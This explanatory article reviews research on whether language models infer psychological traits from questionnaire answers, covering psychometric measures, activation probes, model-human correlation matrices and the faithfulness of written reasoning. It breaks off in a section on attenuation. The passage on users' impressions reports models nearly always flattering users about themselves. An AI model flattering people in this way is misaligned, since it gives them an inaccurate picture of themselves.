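# Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models with Mechanistic Methods

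## What would it mean for a language model to infer a psychological trait?

Psychologists measure traits such as extraversion or loneliness with questionnaires, and scores on different questionnaires tend to be correlated. For example, people who report a lot of loneliness report, on average, less satisfaction with their lives. Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it, reproduce many of these correlations when they fill in questionnaires as a particular person. Research into how they do this combines psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output.

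*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) uses the answers that 272 university students in Taiwan gave on seven questionnaires. These include the UCLA Loneliness Scale, with 20 questions answered from 1 to 4, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with five statements rated from 1 to 7. In the cross-persona task, a prompt might contain one student's 20 loneliness answers, an instruction to respond as the person who gave them, and one life-satisfaction statement, such as "I am satisfied with my life". The model has to produce a number from 1 to 7, which the researchers can compare with the student's own answer to that statement, which is not in the prompt.

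Suppose the student's answers suggest a lot of loneliness and the model outputs a 3. The network may have condensed the 20 answers into something like an estimate of the student's loneliness and derived the 3 from it. Or it may have produced the same 3 by continuing the text as it would any other series of gloomy statements.

### From answers to a trait

Loneliness is a construct, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) defines as a latent property that psychologists measure through observable indicators such as questionnaire answers. A latent trait is a construct treated as a stable quantity that varies between people and explains why their answers correlate. Some constructs in the Taiwanese data are not traits in this strict sense. For example, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule can measure a passing mood or a lasting tendency, depending on the instructions.

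Each question in a questionnaire is called an item. Items that measure the same construct form a subscale, and the whole questionnaire is a scale. The loneliness scale has a single subscale, while the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a 28-item empathy questionnaire, has four. Psychologists use several items per construct because any one answer depends partly on chance effects of wording and attention, which averaging tends to cancel out.

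Nine of the 20 loneliness items are worded so that a high answer means little loneliness. The researchers reverse the scores on these items before averaging, so on a scale from 1 to 4, an answer x becomes 5 − x. Without such items, a person who tends to agree with everything would score as very lonely. These items also make the task harder for a model, which has to infer the direction of each item from its wording.

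Reliability is the extent to which a score is free of random error. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha, although, as *Thinking thrice about sum scores* notes, Louis Guttman derived it before Lee Cronbach did. For a scale of k items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k}{V}\right)$$

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the individual items across people, and V is the variance of people's total scores. If the items were uncorrelated, V would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the larger V is relative to that sum.

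If two items each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.3, their total has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/2.6), or about 0.46. Ten such items give a total variance of 37 and an alpha of about 0.81. Alpha rises only because there are more items, not because the items are better. If one of the two original items is worded in the opposite direction and the researcher forgets to reverse its scores, the correlation becomes −0.3, the total variance falls to 1.4, and alpha is about −0.86.

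When all items have the same variance and the same correlation ρ with each other, the formula for alpha reduces to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of items. *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* shows how to recover ρ from alpha. In the Taiwanese data, subscale alphas range from 0.30 for agreeableness, which has two items, to 0.92 for peace of mind, which has seven. Under the same assumptions, these alphas imply correlations between items of about 0.18 and 0.62. The agreeableness score is therefore less reliable both because it has fewer items and because those items are only weakly correlated. Even a high alpha shows only that the items are related to each other. Whether they measure the trait the scale is named after is a question of construct validity.

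Agreeableness is one of the Big Five traits, the most common framework for describing personality. The other four are extraversion (roughly, sociability and energy), conscientiousness (orderliness and persistence), neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood) and openness (curiosity and imagination). Hsu and colleagues used a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-10. Harada and Hamada used the 60-item BFI-2, which renames neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". Loneliness and life satisfaction are not Big Five traits, though they correlate with some of them.

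Each student has 16 scores, one per subscale. Correlating the subscales with one another across the 272 students gives a 16 × 16 matrix with 120 distinct off-diagonal entries. Hsu and colleagues chose subscales because the seven whole scales would yield only 21 pairs, while a matrix of all 114 items would be full of near-duplicates from the same subscale. This matrix is the human reference against which they compare both the model's answers and its internal states. It describes one group of students, aged 17 to 32, who answered in Traditional Chinese.

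### The parts of a transformer

Hsu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. These are transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one: 4,096 numbers in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). The text passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer adds its output to the running vector:

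$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

This running vector h is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The student's loneliness answers, perhaps hundreds of tokens back, can affect the position where the model answers only through these heads. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each token separately. When researchers refer to neurons in a language model, they usually mean the MLP's individual units.

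At the last token, the network turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The prompt in the cross-persona task ends with "Answer:" and a space, so that the digit forms a separate token. Hsu and colleagues then compare the probabilities of the permitted digits. Suppose the digits 1 to 7 get 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. The main analysis records the most probable digit, which is 3 in this example. Where the researchers want to detect small shifts, they use a probability-weighted average, which is 3.63 here.

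A base model has only learned to predict text. An instruct model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that training on text prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that the further training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, the ability to answer as a lonely student would come largely from the base model. Hsu and colleagues tested seven models in both forms, so they can examine what the further training changes.

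### Four meanings of "trait representation"

The claim that a model "represents extraversion" doesn't specify whose extraversion it represents, or whether it is anyone's. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, warn against confusing three kinds of research: using a model to assess people, using it to simulate people, and assessing the model itself. Studying what happens inside the network requires a slightly finer division.

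The simplest case is recognizing the concept of a trait. Harada and Hamada gave models the 60 BFI-2 items one at a time and asked them to name the Big Five trait each belongs to. A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell the five traits apart from about a fifth of the way through the network onward. Because the task doesn't involve assessing a person, a model could classify all 60 items correctly and still be very bad at estimating how extraverted someone is.

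A model may also represent the trait of a person described in the prompt. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) wrote prompts that describe eight fictional characters in four sentences each. Each character's sentences imply one trait, such as patience or ambition. The researchers could decode the current character's trait almost perfectly from Qwen3-32B's activations at the end of each sentence.

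The inferred trait may also belong to the character the model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed models to act as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over the responses. They did the same for 240 traits. The characters varied most along a line from the default Assistant to fantastical or theatrical figures, and a similar line among the traits had "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at the Assistant's end. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) also studies the model's own expressed behaviour. For each Big Five trait, it identifies an internal feature that is more active when a response shows more of that trait. Studies that give a questionnaire to a model with no persona, as *AI Psychometrics* proposes, also belong here because they describe the default character.

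Finally, a model may represent the trait of the user, the person writing to it. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had models write messages from users who were, say, "friendly and meticulous", and then trained classifiers to predict from the activations whether a message's supposed author was warm or cold, competent or incompetent. At most depths, the classifiers did better than a baseline that used only the words of the message. The models' stated impressions were less reliable. When the supposed user asked for the model's impression of "me", the reply matched the intended warmth only about half the time, because the models nearly always gave a flattering answer. The labels here come from the models' own representation of how a friendly user writes, so the experiment shows that this representation can be recovered from the activations, but provides little evidence about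 how accurate the impressions are for real users.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, and measurements support this. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied dialogues in which the two speakers have different emotions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the direction in activation space that marks the present speaker's emotion is nearly at right angles to the one that marks the same emotion in the other speaker. Emotions are states, not traits, so the parallel is imperfect. But *Many Are My Names* (2026) found a similar separation for behavioural traits. Features tied to the Assistant's characteristic behaviour, such as offering reassurance, also affected characters the model was role-playing, but not characters in stories it was telling.

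However, the network's divisions need not match the four meanings. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for whoever is speaking and whoever is not, but none specific to the user or the Assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey likewise saw no special treatment of traits that the user or the Assistant claimed to have.

The lonely student is both a person the prompt describes and the role the model has to play when it answers. If a classifier detects loneliness just before the answer, that alone would not show whether it is detecting a record of the description or preparation for speaking as the student.

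### Three claims and a rival

Even after we specify whose trait we mean, the claim that "the model represents the student's trait" can be weak or strong. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence.

At the weakest level, inferring a trait means only that information about it can be read from the model's activations. Researchers can test this by training a probe, usually a linear formula, to predict students' actual life-satisfaction scores from the activations recorded just before the model answers, and then testing it on students left out of the training. The probe's accuracy has to be judged against what the prompt alone can predict. The loneliness answers in the prompt already predict life satisfaction without any model, and the activations are computed from the prompt, so they cannot contain more information about the student than it does. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026)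 therefore proposes placing every probe score between a floor, which simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which the full input can predict. If students' loneliness totals explained 30% of the variance in life satisfaction, and the best possible use of all 20 answers explained 40%, then a probe that explained 35% would have recovered half of the difference between the floor and the ceiling.

A further claim is that trait directions are arranged as traits are in people. A trait direction is the difference between the average activation when a trait is high and when it is low. If loneliness and life satisfaction correlate negatively among students, their directions should point away from each other, and the other pairs among the 120 should match human correlations in the same way. This claim is stronger than readability, since a probe could succeed for every trait while the directions bore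 no sensible relation to each other. But a model could get a plausible arrangement merely from similarities in text, such as those between text about loneliness and text about sadness. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotions arranged much as human ratings arrange them, but were not particularly surprised, and expected that a simple model of word meaning might show a similar structure. They also found that the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's had nearly the same arrangement along different directions, so a good match with human correlations does not establish whose traits the directions describe.

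The strongest claim is that the model's answers depend on those directions. For the student, the loneliness answers would affect the life-satisfaction answer through an internal estimate of loneliness, which statisticians call mediation. Bogdan and Lindsey give an example of information that is readable but unused. While their model processes one character's description, the previous character's trait is still readable from the activations. Yet when asked which character has a given trait, the model goes back to the tokens of the original description instead of using that copy. A model might also rely on a trait estimate in a form that no linear probe can find. Hsu and colleagues claim readability for their models, and arrangement mainly for the larger instruct models, but say they have not shown mediation.

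The rival hypothesis is that the model makes no estimate of the trait and only reproduces surface associations from its training text. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) frame the choice as genuine psychological reasoning or sophisticated pattern matching. They gave models people's Big Five answers and had the models predict nine other scales. The models did much better than a baseline built on similarity of meaning between items, so Liu and colleagues conclude in favour of reasoning. In a related check, Hsu and colleagues measured how similar the subscales are in wording and statistically removed that similarity from the match between the model's correlations and the human ones. The match, itself a correlation, fell by less than 0.01 on average.

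These checks count against the crudest rival explanation, that the model matches words, but not against a subtler one, that it relies on learned associations between items. A simplified linear example shows why. Let x₁ to x₂₀ be the student's loneliness answers and yⱼ the model's answer to life-satisfaction item j. With direct associations between items, yⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ, and there are 20 × 5 = 100 separate weights, which the model could have learned from texts about lonely and contented people. If the model instead forms one estimate, t = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, and answers from it, yⱼ = bⱼt, then every weight is a product aᵢbⱼ, and 25 numbers determine all 100 weights. Because subscale scores average over items, both schemes can produce the same correlation matrix. The wording checks rule out only word matching as a source of the 100 weights, and Hsu and colleagues grant that broader learned associations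 remain possible.

Real models are not linear, but an intervention would still have different effects under the two schemes. A researcher could leave the 20 answers in the prompt unchanged, alter the supposed loneliness estimate inside the network, and check whether the answers to all five life-satisfaction items shift together.

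## Can a model predict a person's answers on one questionnaire from answers on another?

Before researchers can trace a psychological inference inside a network, they need to find behaviour that seems to require such an inference. Two studies looked for this behaviour by having models predict people's answers on one questionnaire from their answers on another, then comparing the predictions with the real answers.

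### Two designs

Liu and colleagues used data collected online from 816 Chinese participants during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each prompt, they gave a model one person's answers to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire in words (for example, "You have frequent mood swings: Agree") and asked it to role-play that person and rate the items of another questionnaire. The nine target questionnaires covered stress, coping, trait anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, risk perception and people's sense of their own future. The models came from seven families: GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. Some also ran in a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

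The Big Five are always the input in this design, so it shows only how other traits follow from those five. Hsu and colleagues instead use each of seven questionnaires in turn as the input, and the model fills in the other six. The questionnaires cover loneliness, life satisfaction, empathy, positive and negative affect, peace of mind, the Big Five and self-construal (how far people see themselves as independent or as part of a group). The models are also much smaller: Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion, each in a base and an instruct version. Each target item has its own prompt, in the Traditional Chinese wording that the students saw. Across all seven rounds, a model answers 684 items for each student, or about 186,000 for the whole sample.

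Liu and colleagues use the numbers that a model writes. Hsu and colleagues keep only the most probable digit, which discards some information. In the earlier example, that digit was 3 and the probability-weighted average was 3.63. For another student, the digits 1 to 7 might have probabilities of 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The most probable digit is again 3, but the average is only 2.96. Averaging the digits over a subscale's items restores some of the difference, since the two students are unlikely to tie on every item. If all students tie on a subscale, it has no variance and its correlations are undefined. This is probably why, in a check on 50 students, the most probable digits gave usable correlations for only 94 to 98 of the 102 pairs of subscales from different questionnaires, while the weighted averages gave usable correlations for all 102.

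Hsu and colleagues calculate the model's correlation between loneliness and life satisfaction by correlating the students' real loneliness scores with the life-satisfaction scores the model produced from those scores. They get a second value for the same pair when life satisfaction is the input instead. The main comparison by Liu and colleagues also correlates real scores with model output, using participants' real Big Five scores and the model's predictions.

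### Pattern correlation and slope

Two numbers summarize how the model's correlations compare with the human ones. The pattern correlation, which Hsu and colleagues call "alignment r", is the correlation between the two sets of entries. It is high when the same pairs of traits come out strong, weak, positive or negative in both. The slope comes from regressing the model's entries on the human ones, and it measures how much the model stretches or shrinks them. Here are three invented models and three pairs of traits:

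| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and life satisfaction | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Empathic concern and positive affect | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Extraversion and positive affect | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pattern correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Slope | | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Intercept | | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Model A has the right pattern but makes every relation half as strong again. Model B adds 0.1 to everything. Neither the pattern correlation nor the slope registers this, and only the intercept does, which is the correlation the regression predicts for the model where the human one is zero. Model C gets the two positive relations the wrong way round. Its slope is lower than Model A's, even though its correlations are slightly more spread out, because the slope depends on both the pattern and the spread:

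$$\text{slope} = \text{pattern correlation} \times \frac{\text{SD of the model's correlations}}{\text{SD of the human correlations}}$$

So when the pattern is imperfect, the slope understates how extreme the model's correlations are.

### How closely the models match people

For Gemini 2.5, Liu and colleagues report an R² of 0.92 and a slope of 1.42. All the models they tested had an R² above 0.88 and a slope above 1. When they correlated Gemini's predicted scales only with each other, R² was 0.91 and the slope was 1.41, so the result doesn't depend on having the real Big Five scores on one side of each correlation.

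Qwen 14B Instruct matched the Taiwanese data best, with a pattern correlation of 0.81 and a slope of 1.53. Gemini's 0.92 is an R², the square of the pattern correlation. The comparable R² for Qwen is about 0.65, and Gemini's pattern correlation is about 0.96. Dividing each slope by its pattern correlation gives the spread of the model's correlations relative to the human ones, which is about 1.5 for Gemini and nearly 2 for Qwen. This comparison is rough because Qwen's figures are averages over the seven inputs and the two studies used different people, questionnaires, prompts and models.

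Among the models that Hsu and colleagues tested, larger ones matched the human pattern better and had steeper slopes. The smallest instruct models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, had slopes of 0.52 and 0.53, so they made traits look less related than they are in people. Slopes were still below 1 for the 3-billion-parameter models, at 0.64 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama, but rose to 1.41 for Qwen 7B and 1.35 for Llama 8B. Base models usually had lower slopes than their instruct versions, by 0.22 on average. Llama 8B Base, for example, had a slope of 1.00, but this doesn't mean that it reproduced the human correlations exactly, because an imperfect pattern with too much spread can also have a slope of 1.

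Even two groups of people wouldn't produce identical correlation matrices, so Hsu and colleagues also compared humans with humans. They randomly split the 272 students into two halves 2,000 times and compared the halves' matrices each time. Two base models, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, had pattern correlations at or below the low end of the range for the human halves. Llama's slope was within the human range, and Qwen's was near its upper edge. This comparison favors the models, because each half contains only 136 students and chance differences between the halves lower their agreement. A model's matrix and the reference matrix are both based on the same 272 students, so the models' lower pattern correlations probably aren't just sampling noise. Hsu and colleagues didn't make this comparison for the instruct models, including Qwen 14B Instruct.

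Both base models also had intercepts above nearly all of those in the human distribution. Across all 14 models the median intercept was 0.10, so traits that are unrelated in people tended to have a slight positive correlation in the models. With a slope of 1.5, an intercept of 0.10 would turn a human correlation of 0.4 into 0.7, but −0.4 into only −0.5. Hsu and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including a tendency to agree with statements, which reverse scoring doesn't fully cancel, but they didn't test them.

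### Matching the matrix and predicting a person

These figures don't measure how well a model predicts a particular student's life satisfaction. The model's entry in the matrix combines the student's real loneliness score with the model's answer, and the student's own life-satisfaction answers are used only in the human correlation. To see how much matching that correlation can differ from predicting a student's answers, suppose loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −0.5 in people, and a model sees only the loneliness score.

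A model could predict life satisfaction from loneliness with a straight line sloping down. The model's correlation between the two traits is then −1, twice the human value of −0.5. Its predictions correlate at 0.5 with people's real life satisfaction, which is the best that any straight-line prediction from this score can do. Adding random noise to the predictions until the model's correlation is exactly −0.5 matches the human matrix entry, but the predictions then correlate with the real scores at only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So a model can improve its match with the matrix by predicting individuals worse. This is also consistent with the study by Liu and colleagues, in which models with steeper slopes predicted people better (R² = 0.95 between the two).

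A model can even produce a good correlation matrix without being given any real person's answers. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, collected 376 Americans' opinions on 64 statements. They then gave GPT-4o one statement with each of the five possible answers in turn, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and asked it to predict the answer to another statement. For each pair of statements, they correlated the five supplied answers with the five predictions. These correlations matched the human ones at 0.77. Many of the model's correlations were close to −1 or 1, as one would expect if it gives nearly the same prediction every time it is given the same answer.

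For the five models that Liu and colleagues report in detail, the average correlation between predicted and real scores was between 0.37 and 0.44 when the model had only the Big Five answers. That is about 14% to 20% of the variance, so their conclusion that models "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits" seems too strong. They argue that such correlations are a poor test of the model, since 20 Big Five answers contain limited information about, for example, someone's coping style. This is a fair reason to compare the model with the best available predictor, but it doesn't make the predictions precise.

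Ma and Powell compared GPT-4o with a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on the human data, at predicting people's attitudes. Both used a person's answers to the eight most similarly worded statements. GPT-4o chose exactly the right one of five answers 45.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the random forest and 29.4% for chance. GPT-4o's improvement over chance was therefore almost four fifths as large as the random forest's, and the random forest also missed most of the answers that GPT-4o missed.

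More information about a person doesn't always help much. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are models that each imitate a specific person, on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. Each twin received its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, 279 of them about personality. The twins' answers correlated with the people's at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.145 for prompts with only demographic information. On a measure of how close the answers were, where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, a prompt with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 0.20 isn't directly comparable with the 0.37 to 0.44 above, because these outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, are less closely related to the input than life satisfaction is to loneliness.

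Peng and colleagues also point out that correlations can look much higher when researchers compute them across questions for one person. That calculation rewards a model for predicting that nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others. Their 0.20 is a correlation across people for one outcome, which is the relevant kind for testing whether the model distinguishes one person from another.

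A model can get a low average error without using any information about the person, because a guess near the average is never very far off. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models fill in a Big Five questionnaire as the author of a set of social-media posts. The models did better for people near the middle of a trait than for those at the extremes, where they often stayed close to central values. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examined 12 experimental comparisons in the data set behind the 500-question twins. The twins reproduced group-level effects well, but after statistical adjustment, the median correlation between a twin's response and that of the person it represented was 0.028.

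### Copying, order, names and format

The good match with the human matrix could still come from something in the prompt that has little to do with psychology. The most obvious candidate is copying. For two subscales of the same questionnaire, such as extraversion and neuroticism, the student's own answers are in the prompt and a model could reuse them. For subscales of different questionnaires it can't. Hsu and colleagues compared the two cases across nine models. The model's correlation differed from the human one by 0.293 on average within a questionnaire and by 0.284 between questionnaires, so having the answers in the prompt gave no advantage. (The size of both numbers is worth noticing. A high pattern correlation is compatible with large errors in the individual entries.)

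This comparison wouldn't catch a cruder kind of copying. If a student has circled mostly high numbers, a model could continue with high numbers, whatever the next questionnaire measures. Reverse-worded items offset this, but the affect, self-construal and life-satisfaction questionnaires don't have any. This kind of copying would make unrelated traits correlate positively, which is what the intercepts show. It wouldn't explain why the models get strong negative correlations right, so it could account for at most part of the result.

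Item order seems to matter very little. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the 20 Big Five items for every prompt, Gemini's slope went from 1.42 to 1.41. When they asked for one target item at a time, it stayed at 1.42. This second check matters more, because a model that answers a whole questionnaire at once can keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

Hsu and colleagues tested how scale names and chat formatting affect the results, using Qwen 14B Instruct and a subset of 50 students. Their standard prompts name the input questionnaire and are raw text, without the special markers that normally surround each conversation turn in prompts for instruct models. Without the names, the pattern correlation was 0.75 and the slope 1.40. With the chat markers, they were 0.77 and 1.33. Both correlations are slightly below the full sample's 0.81, but correlations from 50 students are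 noisier, so the difference may not come from the prompts.

Removing a questionnaire's name doesn't hide what it measures, though. A model that reads "I lack companionship" doesn't need the title "UCLA Loneliness Scale" to tell that the item measures loneliness. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes a test in which models judged whether an item measures a construct, given the construct's definition. They could do this for established questionnaires but were near chance for a newer kind of test built from realistic scenarios. The name-removal check shows that the match doesn't depend on the printed name, but the model may still recognize a familiar questionnaire and recall what usually goes with it.

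### Similarity of wording

Liu and colleagues used a baseline that relied on item wording. A smaller language model scored how relevant each Big Five item is to each target item, and the researchers used these scores as fixed weights to combine a person's Big Five answers. They reversed the predictions for reverse-worded items by hand. The baseline had a slope of 0.99 and an R² of 0.52, well below the large models' R² of 0.88 or more. Wording, combined with these manual reversals, was still enough to recover about half of the variation in the human correlations.

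Hsu and colleagues instead removed similarity of wording from the match statistically. They measured it with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and computed the partial correlation between the model's matrix B and the human matrix H, given the matrix S of similarities between subscales:

$$r_{BH \cdot S} = \frac{r_{BH} - r_{BS}\,r_{HS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{BS}^2)(1 - r_{HS}^2)}}$$

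The match fell by less than 0.01 on average, whether the embeddings came from each model's own input layer or from a separate multilingual model. The largest drop for any model was 0.036.

How much this rules out depends on how well S captures what a reader could learn from the wording, and ordinary embeddings capture it badly. *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) gives an example from a widely used embedding model, in which "I am the life of the party" has a similarity of 0.32 to "I make friends easily" and 0.35 to "I keep in the background". These similarities reflect that all three items are about social behaviour, but not that the last is the opposite of the first, and people's answers to such opposites are often negatively correlated.

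Hommel and Arslan retrained this model, first on pairs of contradictory sentences so that opposites would have negative similarity, and then to predict the correlations of about 74,000 pairs of questionnaire items from existing surveys. They tested the result, SurveyBot3000, on 246 items, using answers from 387 people. Its predictions, from the text alone, correlated with the real correlations at 0.59 for pairs of items and 0.84 for pairs of scales, compared with 0.33 and 0.50 for the original embeddings. Other methods can produce negative correlations for opposites without retraining on survey answers. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports one that accounts for 55% of the variance in its comparison with human data on values.

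Suppose a model's matrix correlates at 0.80 with the human one. If a similarity measure correlates at 0.33 with both matrices, controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of 0.78. If it correlates at 0.84 with both, the partial correlation falls to 0.32. A small drop may therefore only mean that the similarity measure was a weak control. These combinations of values are invented, and nobody has run SurveyBot3000, which learned from English items, on the Taiwanese data.

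Ma and Powell's approach is less vulnerable to the problem with opposites. They kept only pairs of statements with low similarity, which should remove opposites too, because ordinary embeddings place opposites close together. GPT-4o's match with the human correlations fell from 0.77 to 0.72, so most of the match remained without similar wording. The model still relied on wording to some extent, and it tended to overestimate the relation between statements that sound alike but whose answers aren't closely related in people.

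Using SurveyBot3000 as S wouldn't fix the control either. SurveyBot3000 has learned from survey data which traits go together, so removing its predictions would remove psychological knowledge along with the effects of wording. Any model that reproduces the human matrix would then appear to lose most of its match, however it worked. SurveyBot3000 does show that a system can predict most of the variation in how scales correlate without being given anyone's answers when it makes its predictions. Large language models may well have learned the same regularities. Hommel and Arslan note that such models have presumably seen items from existing questionnaires together in online studies and public collections. A model could use these learned associations to produce a good matrix without estimating the person's traits.

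### What models write before they answer

The thinking models in Liu and colleagues' study write out their reasoning, which seems to offer a more direct view of how they make predictions. Liu and colleagues had four other language models read these reasoning traces and list the Big Five items each prediction relied on. They averaged the lists into a profile of 20 importance scores. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to people's real answers and took its weights as the importance each item should have.

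The two profiles correlated at 0.981 when summed over the items of each Big Five trait, but at only 0.207 for single items. At the trait level, for example, the models used neuroticism where it is informative. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models first form a general idea of the person's traits and then reason from that, without working out which items matter most.

The contrast between 0.981 and 0.207 is less informative than it looks. At the trait level, each target has only five values to compare, and even the wording-based predictor reached 0.787 against the human weights. At the item level, several questions measure the same trait and their answers correlate, so the statistical model can shift weight from one to another without predicting much worse. The human item weights are therefore not a very firm standard. The annotation may also hide differences between items. If a trace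 says only that the person is "prone to worry", an annotator has to credit all the neuroticism items equally, even if the network used them differently.

In a second analysis, Liu and colleagues extracted the short personality summaries from the traces and used them as input. Each model predicted people's answers from the 20 scores, the summary alone, or both. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and people's real scores, with the slope in brackets.

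| Model | Summary only | Scores only | Summary and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.361 (1.36) | 0.376 (1.38) | 0.402 (1.44) |
| GLM | 0.395 (1.44) | 0.418 (1.52) | 0.421 (1.54) |
| Qwen | 0.399 (1.51) | 0.432 (1.56) | 0.435 (1.61) |
| Claude | 0.403 (1.54) | 0.442 (1.62) | 0.445 (1.65) |
| Gemini | 0.345 (1.33) | 0.374 (1.41) | 0.389 (1.44) |

The summary is only a few sentences long, but on its own it preserves 91% to 96% of the correlation obtained with the scores. Evidence from richer data is mixed. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), earlier work found that summarizing interviews hardly reduced accuracy, but that a summary of people's answers to 500 survey questions did worse than the full set.

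Liu and colleagues call the gain from combining summary and scores synergy, and suggest that the summary contains "emergent, second-order information". For three of the five models the gain is 0.003. The model wrote the summary from the 20 answers, so the summary can't add information about the person, though it can contain inferences the model has already made and perhaps even part of the answer. The paper's example, from a trace about risk perception, describes the person as "often overestimating the probability of negative events". A model given this sentence hardly needs to infer anything from personality to fill in the risk questionnaire.

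Even a perfectly informative summary wouldn't show that the model used it in the original run. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer from a shortcut directly from the prompt to the answer. The summary-only condition shows that the first path could work, because the summary contains enough information. But the original prompt also contained the 20 scores, so the model could have answered from them directly.

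Language models may also be unable to tell from a trace which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in solving mathematical problems by restarting the reasoning many times before and after the step and counting how often the same final answer came out. In one trace, two steps about a possible mistake look almost the same, but one had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable models that judged the steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable. The annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues had a similar task, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right, since the same plausible text could have misled them all.

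Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models puzzles that require looking up one fact after another. Where the model stated an intermediate result, they replaced its activations with those from a run with a different result. The 4-billion-parameter model then gave the answer that follows from the substituted result in 77% of cases, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did so in 55%. Editing the written text changed the larger model's answer more often, in 88% of cases, so experiments on text alone may overstate how much the original reasoning mattered. These puzzles can't be solved without the intermediate results, whereas a model might well rate an anxiety item from a few neuroticism answers in one step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to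 Causal Grounding*, likewise conclude that it isn't enough for the written reasoning to resemble the model's internal concepts, and that one has to remove those concepts and see whether the answer changes.

The written summary can't be the whole mechanism in the psychometric task. Liu and colleagues found slopes above 1 in ordinary chat mode too, and the models that Hsu and colleagues tested read the student's answers and output a single digit without writing any reasoning. If those models summarize the student's personality, they must do it in their activations.

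## Why do models make traits look more strongly related than they are in people?

With Gemini's slope of 1.42, two traits that correlate at 0.30 in people would correlate at about 0.43 in the model's answers. This amplification could come from an idealized internal picture of how traits go together. It could also be a side effect of predicting people's answers from limited information, in which case it would be poor evidence that the model represents traits at all.

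### Random error in people's answers

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model acts as an "idealized participant". People lose concentration, misread items and answer differently depending on their mood, which adds noise to their answers. A model that answers everyone's questionnaires in one consistent style would leave this noise out, so Liu and colleagues describe amplification as noise filtering.

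Random error weakens correlations because it is unrelated to anything else. Psychologists call this attenuation, and they correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\alpha_x\,\alpha_y}}$$

If two scales correlate at 0.30 and have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.56, or about 0.40. A model that produced 0.40 for this pair would match the relation between the traits themselves, even though it would appear to amplify the human correlation.

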